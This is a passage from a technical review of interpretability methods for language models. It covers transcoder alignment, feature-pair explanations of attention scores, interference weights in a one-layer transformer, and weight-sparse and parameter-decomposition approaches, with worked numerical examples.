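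Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between two such tables. Here it is 3/(√3 × 3) ≈ 0.58, even though the outputs match exactly. Comparing full tables takes a lot of compute in a large model, so Olah multiplies both tables by random vectors and compares the results. A transcoder might still satisfy this check by learning barely active features with steep slopes.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

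In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied Jacobian alignment to 13 public per-layer transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They looked for "neuron features", which read and write in nearly the same directions as one of the model's own neurons. In late layers, neuron features were usually a minority of features but typically accounted for about half or more of feature activity. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activity was 58% in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Neuron features were much less common in early layers.

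At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's overall Jacobian alignment with the MLP was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Retraining from a different random start gave a similar result. Two transcoders with about 256,000 features each had only 20,400 in common, and 12,600 of these were neuron features.

This result is surprising because researchers adopted transcoders on the assumption that single neurons are too mixed in meaning to be useful. It suggests that the edges between neuron features are the most trustworthy part of a per-layer graph. In one supporting example, removing the contributions of neuron features that match known arithmetic neurons reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

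The other features may still be meaningful. Transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases in 76% of the cases tested, while single neurons had almost none. Low alignment is also hard to interpret because, as Olah cautions, superposition may blur the model's own slopes. Shabalin and Piotrowski add that slopes describe only small changes. They also say they did not test faithfulness by intervening on the features.

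Shabalin and Piotrowski also took a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They read this as a sign that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the model's own computation. But a feature that correctly merges the work of several layers would also differ from any single neuron, so the correlation is not enough to tell a useful merger from a skipped step.

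## Explaining attention by pairs of features

The attribution graphs in the previous section hold attention patterns fixed, so they cannot show why a model attended to a particular token. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Attention* that when a model answers a multiple-choice question, all the interesting logic is in choosing which option to attend to. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain these choices by writing each attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each of the two tokens. They call the terms QK attributions, after the queries and keys that attention compares.

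### The score as a sum over pairs

Take one attention head. Let x be the residual stream at the query position, the token that receives information, and let y be the residual stream at the key position, a token it could receive information from. The head's score for this pair of positions is

score = xᵀWy,

where the table W combines the head's query weights and key weights. An SAE splits each residual stream into features, a constant and an error:

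x = Σ aᵢdᵢ + b + e and y = Σ cⱼdⱼ + b + e′.

Here aᵢ and cⱼ are the activities of the features at the two positions, dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions, b is the SAE's bias, and e and e′ are the parts it fails to reconstruct. Multiplying out gives

score = Σ aᵢcⱼ(dᵢᵀWdⱼ) + terms that contain a bias or an error.

For example, suppose two features are active on each side. The query features have activities 2 and 1, and the key features have activities 1 and 3. Each feature pair's term is the product of the two activities and the pair's weight:

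| | Key feature A (activity 1) | Key feature B (activity 3) | Key-side bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (activity 2) | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 0.6 |
| Query feature 2 (activity 1) | 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 |
| Query-side bias | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The feature pairs add up to 3 and the bias terms to 1.2. If the error terms add −0.2, the score is 4.

These terms fit the definition of an interaction exactly. The four-term formula gives 2 for query feature 1 and key feature A, whichever other features are present, because every other term in the score depends on at most one of these two features. The score of two different tokens has no interactions among three or more features, so the rival Shapley indices would agree on every pair. A term that combines the query-side bias with a key feature does not depend on which query features are active, so it is part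 of that key feature's separate effect.

The error terms make the sum exact for any set of directions, so exactness is no evidence that the features are the right ones, as with the local copies in the previous section. The sum is also exact only if any normalization before the head is treated as a fixed linear step. In models with rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens by rotating queries and keys, W changes with that distance.

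### Head loadings

Explaining a head's score is useful only if that head matters for the step in question. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph, which they call its head loading. For an edge from feature s to feature t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × (attention from t's token to s's token),

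where a_s and a_t are the features' activities, v_s and v_t are their directions, and V_h and O_h are the weights that determine what the head copies.

This calculation is impractical with transcoders, because an edge between distant layers can pass through a chain of heads. With 12 heads per layer and five layers in between, the edge can pass through one head or none at each layer in 13⁵, or about 370,000, ways, not counting the choice of tokens along the way. Kamath and colleagues instead use SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer and passes through at most one head.

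The drawback is that the model's own MLPs now lie between the features. Their contribution to an edge is no longer linear, so the researchers approximate it with slopes, which may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt being studied. They also tried SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, and replacements for those layers called multi-token transcoders. With both, errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the attributions.

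The same pair of features can raise the attention score in one head and lower it in another, so an explanation of the pair's effect must name the head. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when the color is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from broadly similar features on "banana", so the edges alone did not explain the difference. But different heads carried that input. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the scores of one group, the concordance heads, and lowered those of another, the discordance heads. The pair "banana" and "red" did the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

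### Three prompts

The first main example is induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The older attribution graph had a direct edge from "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model copied the name.

The QK attributions showed two steps. At the first "Sally", features for a first name interacted with features for a title before a name, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This moved the information that the previous word was "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. At the second "Aunt", the scores of the important heads came from two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles.

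To test the second step, the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The heads could still copy its content from the "Sally" token, so the test isolates the effect of where they attend.

In the second example, Haiku completed *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("the opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". A small number of heads carried the edges from "small" features to "large" features. "Opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side both contributed to these heads' attention scores. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict "petit" itself or French synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

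Models can differ in which features are on the query side and which are on the key side. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) analyses a similar task, turning "large" into "small", in a model trained to use sparse attention. In that model, features related to "opposite" were on the key side.

The third example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C). The heads that copied "B" to the answer had high attention scores where a "correct answer" feature was active. Part of the score came from pairing this feature with a query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer, and part came from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even without such a question. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of B. In two further tests, they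 also strengthened it on the tokens of A or C. They report that these tests confirmed the mechanism. They could not fully trace how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

None of the three tests isolates a pair. Suppressing the "opposite" features removes every pair they belong to. The resulting change in the score follows from the formula, so only the change in the model's answer is new information.

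*Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* uses Llama 3 models to challenge the third account. If the options come before the question, the model cannot mark one as correct while reading them, because earlier tokens receive no information from later ones. Yet the 70-billion-parameter model answered 91.8% of science questions correctly in this order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order, and nearly the same heads contributed most to its answers in both orders. This is good evidence that the feature is not the only mechanism. But one head can respond to many feature pairs, so, as the post partly acknowledges, the same heads might use different pairs in the two orders, a difference that QK attributions might reveal but a list of heads would not.

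Negative pairs can also decide the outcome. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers gave Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement of harmful intent preceded the question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The usual pair still raised the score of the correct answer, but a refusal feature on the query side interacted negatively with harm-related features on the key side. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Someone who looked only at the largest positive pairs would conclude that the heads were still selecting the correct answer.

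### Two pairings in one score

If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". Two pairs of features raise the score of "Sue": a "Mary" feature on the query side with a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features on both sides. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak.

Suppose each of the two pairings contributes 2 and the cross terms contribute 0. Now compare a head in which all four combinations contribute 1:

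| | Separate: "token after 'Mary'" | Separate: "name of aunt/uncle" | Mixed: "token after 'Mary'" | Mixed: "name of aunt/uncle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Name of aunt/uncle" | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both heads give "Sue" a score of 4, and every feature has a total of 2 in both. Separate rankings of query features and key features would therefore be identical for both heads. But if only "Mary" is active on the query side and only "name of aunt/uncle" on the key side, the first head's score is 0 and the second's is 1. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* makes the same objection to finding sparse features for queries and keys separately, because this does not show how the two sets interact.

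The mixed table has rank one, meaning it is one list of query strengths multiplied by one list of key strengths. The separate table has rank two. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the real table has rank at least two, and they call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification because several other pairs also contribute.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) estimates such ranks without an SAE. For a chosen property, the method averages the products of query and key entries over cases where the two tokens match on it, then subtracts the average over cases where they don't. The difference isolates the dimensions that the head uses to match that property. On small attention heads trained on two known properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had enough for both. When it didn't,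 the head stored the properties in superposition, and parts of one interacted with parts of the other. Cross terms can therefore come from a shortage of dimensions. The method finds only properties that researchers choose to test.

### Competition between positions

An exact account of one score does not explain the attention pattern, because the softmax function makes positions compete. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all positions. With only one competitor, the score of 4 from the first example could lead to very different amounts of attention:

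| Score of the explained position | Score of the competitor | Attention to the explained position |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.12 |

The list of feature pairs for the explained position is the same in every row. Some of its terms may have no effect on attention. For example, the 0.6 in the first example comes from a query feature and the key-side bias. The bias is the same at every position, so this term raises all the scores equally and cancels out in the softmax.

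Subtracting one list of terms from the other explains why one position gets more attention than another, because the difference between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights. But in a long text, many positions compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for all of them, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Liu and Deng also note that raw scores are not enough to tell whether a feature wins this competition, so they classify features by the attention those features give or receive after the softmax.

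Competition also produces rules that depend on what is absent. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for "distractors" in GPT-2 Small. A distractor is a key feature that scores higher than the usual one for the same query but lowers the head's output feature. For example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" might promote "English" unless the text also mentions Montreal. A rough check of the weights found a distractor for most of the features. Texts that contained one also tended to activate the output feature less.

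A head could similarly attend to A if A is present and to B otherwise, simply by giving A a higher score. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *HeadVis* that they would miss such logic because they studied only one pair of positions at a time.

### Compensation by later heads

Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of Haiku's attention heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". They suspect this is because of the hydra effect, in which a head in a later layer starts attending to a token when an earlier head stops. They needed to alter fewer than half as many heads when they held the attention patterns of all the others fixed, which supports this explanation.

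Heads that can replace each other behave like the inputs to an OR rule, so altering one head may have little effect even if its feature pairs are important. Attributions for the original prompt do not reveal the replacement heads, because those heads attend to the token only after the other head is altered.

### A head's role beyond one prompt

Kamath and colleagues name each head after what it does on the prompt under study and do not expect the name to describe its behavior more generally. *HeadVis* presents a tool for checking whether such a name fits more generally by examining one head's attention across a large body of text.

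One early attention head in Haiku had seemed to measure the width of lines by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours. Based on the feature pairs, the head appeared to handle every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

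The head that selects multiple-choice answers also has a broader role. None of the texts where it attended most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In texts such as sentiment classification and dialogue, it paired features for content marked as relevant with features indicating that the model was about to produce that content. The features differed from task to task, but the head's key weights mapped the "correct answer" feature close to other markers of relevance. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general behaviour, but they have examined only a few examples and cannot yet describe it precisely enough to test.

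Feature pairs can also explain attention that looks arbitrary from the words alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a third head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The top pair was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambian feature. An earlier head had copied the Zambian feature to the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with the other African countries gave a median of 0.27. This fits a wider pattern in which the head attends between places that do not belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities from one country and one from elsewhere, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

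A single attention head may be the wrong unit to explain. Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model and found that restricting each feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that some behaviours are spread over several heads, though Luger and colleagues have no confirmed example from a real language model. If so, a list of feature pairs for one head would describe only part of such behaviours.

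## Separating used from unused connections in a one-layer transformer

Attribution graphs and QK attributions explain one prompt at a time, and an explanation of one prompt may not hold for another. A network's weights are the same for every input, so researchers hope to read the connections between its features once, as one reads a computer program. The main obstacle is that a trained network contains many strong connections that do nothing useful.

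A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature on another through the linear parts of a network. If the first feature writes a direction to the residual stream and the second reads one from it, their virtual weight is the dot product of the two directions. An edge in an attribution graph is the first feature's activity multiplied by such a weight. Most virtual weights describe one feature's separate effect, and interactions arise where these effects combine at a nonlinear step.

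### Why superposition creates interference weights

In the earlier example of superposition, three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose a network has to recover the features by computing ReLU(WᵀWx), where x lists their strengths and each column of W is one feature's direction. The virtual weights WᵀW are 1 from each feature to itself and −0.5 from each feature to each of the others.

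| Active features | Readings before the ReLU | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The weights of −0.5 never help, and they are harmful when features are active together. They are interference weights, which are useless or harmful virtual weights that result from superposition. Training cannot remove them while all three features share the plane.

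Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained it again from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They then replaced copying with a harder task, computing ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random table of intended connections among 128 features and v is a constant. With only 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

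They consider two definitions of interference. One compares each virtual weight with the value it would take if training could set all the virtual weights directly. The other checks whether removing each weight raises the loss. Both take too much computation for large models with millions of features. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying single prompts with attribution graphs.

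### Rewriting the transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization, so every linear route through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every connection between inputs, features and output logits. Each input is one of 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions in the text.

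| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21 million |
| Input to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to logit | 17 million |
| Input to logit, through each attention head | 84 million |
| Input to feature, through each attention head | 84 million |
| Input to input, in each head's attention scores | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the original number of parameters. When the transcoder's error is added back, the expanded model reproduces the original's outputs exactly, but this match holds by construction. The virtual weights are all products of the same few matrices, so they cannot vary independently, and removing a single virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

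### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities:

effectiveness(w) = ½ · average of Varₚ(a),

where a lists the changes that the weight makes to the logits, and Varₚ is their variance, weighted by the model's output probabilities p. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, here with and without the weight. For a weight that leads directly to the logit of token j, the formula becomes

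½ · w² · average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where s is the activity of the source, which is 1 when an input token is present.

To score a weight that leads to a feature, they recompute the feature's activity without that weight. The score therefore also counts weights that keep a feature off, which attribution graphs omit.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats. For a weight that leads to the logit of token j,

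helpfulness(w) = average of [ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the correct token].

For example, take a weight of 2 from a token that is present:

| | pⱼ = 0.5 | pⱼ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Change in loss on removal, if j is correct | +1.43 | +2.00 |
| Change in loss on removal, if j is wrong | −0.57 | −0.0009 |

The same weight is 250 times as effective when token j is a plausible continuation. When j has a probability of 0.5, the weight lowers the loss on average only if j is correct more than 28% of the time.

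Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights from about 537 million tokens of text. Calculating helpfulness takes little computation for weights that lead to a logit, but much more for the other three kinds of connection. A typical weight also helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so estimating even the sign of its average helpfulness takes a lot of data. They therefore measured helpfulness for only a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

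### From "IN" to "utions"

The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN", the start of a neurotransmitter's name, with "E". The last token before the answer is "IN", and its largest direct weight to any logit is to the one for "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so the second term of the helpfulness formula is always zero and the weight can only raise the loss.

The damage is slight because other routes lower the logit of "utions", which keeps its probability close to zero. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case endings. As with Neural Interaction Detection, a large weight is not evidence of a large effect. A summary based on the largest weight would describe a rule that never improves a prediction.

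The correct answer, "E", also depends on adding the routes together. The direct route favours " Mrs", the attention route favours "ely" and the MLP route favours "ATION". None of them ranks "E" first, but it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

This model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have reduced its interference. It probably would not have eliminated the interference, because interference weights remained in the toy models that Olah and colleagues trained to convergence.

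The largest weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they lead to pieces of Chinese characters. Effectiveness is an imperfect filter. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, ranking by effectiveness moves irrelevant Arabic tokens down but leaves harmful weights among the helpful ones.

Another feature shows how a list of weights can hide an interaction. It activates strongly only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of code declarations, yet its weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. These weights explain little, because the position inputs from the direct route and the attention route add up to a nearly constant amount.

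The feature's activation depends on both the current token and the earlier text. Code tokens such as "public" supply input to the feature through attention, both on line breaks and on other whitespace. Large negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep the feature off there. These weights are among the feature's most effective and helpful, but a reader who looked only for what activates the feature would miss them.

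### How many connections remain

To see how many weights the model needs, Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens.

| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
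| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights instead reduced performance far more at every level. Keeping only the most effective 1% of weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, also lowered performance substantially.

The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each of the six kinds of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

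In the random sample, 47.6% of weights had positive average helpfulness. The share was still tens of percent after excluding weights whose helpfulness was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Keeping every helpful connection would therefore leave tens of millions to interpret, even in a one-layer model.

However, an estimated 2.43% of all weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The smaller share is about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues calculated these shares by adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which ignores interactions, such as those between two weights that can replace each other. They did not build and test a model with only 2.43% of the connections, so the result does not show that such a model would work 90% as well.

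Arora, Acharya and colleagues raise this objection to the 2025 toy model in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). They replicated the harder version and trained a ranking of its weights so that the loss would stay low when all but the top-ranked weights were removed, however many were kept. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, and the trained ranking did better than rankings based on weight size or on how often two features are active together. The toy model has only 16,384 virtual weights, so this does not show that the approach would work on 331 million.

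Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would make their model much sparser, because so many of its weights help a little. They suspect the problem is their basis, the set of units between which they count connections. Suppose each of 50 tokens that end words raises the logits of the same 1,000 tokens that begin words. This takes 50,000 direct weights, but only 1,050 if the basis includes a feature for "end of word". They note that some of their transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, and that the attention heads probably do too.

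### Training a network with few weights

Another option is to prevent most connections from forming. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. According to the online comment *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, this is a straightforward way to be sure there are no interference weights, but it makes training very expensive. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

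To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it while every other unit stayed fixed at its average activity. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quote, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head uses the first unit to find the quote and the second to copy its type.

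The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a longer list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the full model failed on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

But a circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the method on small models trained on simple stories and found four problems:

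- The search found a circuit for a meaningless task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. It was more than 95% accurate with about 30 units, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".
- In one circuit, a head attended equally to every token, although in the full model it attended mainly to the name.
- Some units had different roles in the circuit and in the full model.
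- Circuits often failed on slightly different prompts.

The last test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. On other prompts, where both names had the same gender, only the first rule gives the right pronoun, and the full model was right on 81% of them. Many of the 77 successful searches found only the second rule.

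Drori blames the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set removed units to zero instead of their average activity, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the search by testing single weights on general text. They remove a weight, and a language model writes a short rule for when it matters. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had rules that reliably passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model of the same design as Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70m,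 another ordinary language model. The rules mostly concern one or two neighbouring tokens, and they show when a weight matters but not what it does.

### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition keeps the trained network and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which splits the parameters into components that add up to the original parameters, with as few as possible needed for any one input and each as simple as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) called that version impractical because it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings, and proposed one that removes components at random during training.

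*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. This version writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A second network estimates which subcomponents matter at each token. An optimization procedure, called an adversary, then removes the others in whole or in part to change the model's output as much as possible.

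The adversary guards against cancellation. If one subcomponent raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though each affects it. A search that only removes everything at once could therefore discard the pair. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition suspects that such cancellations explain the unfaithful circuits, and recommends the same remedy.

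The model used 9,972 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 at each token, or 2.1%. The 2.1% is not comparable with the 2.43% above, because different tokens use different subcomponents, and a description that covers all inputs needs all of them. Writing them all down takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they replace have 28 million.

The short description also loses accuracy. The original model's loss was 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents that mattered at each token raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which the original model had reached after about 8 to 12% of its training. The adversary could also badly damage the output by removing only supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.8 nats after 20 steps of its search and 40 nats after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but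 not complete robustness, because an unlimited adversary can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter.

The subcomponents usually span several attention heads, which is one advantage over analyzing single heads. How they combine is less clear. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated which subcomponents interact inside the MLPs, based on how strongly two of them feed the same neurons and how often both matter at the same token. Most pairs scored low, but a few subcomponents interacted with almost all the others, and one layer had so many interactions that they suspect its decomposition is faulty. Turner and colleagues also expect interference between the components that such methods find, because components in different layers still pass information through the same crowded residual stream.
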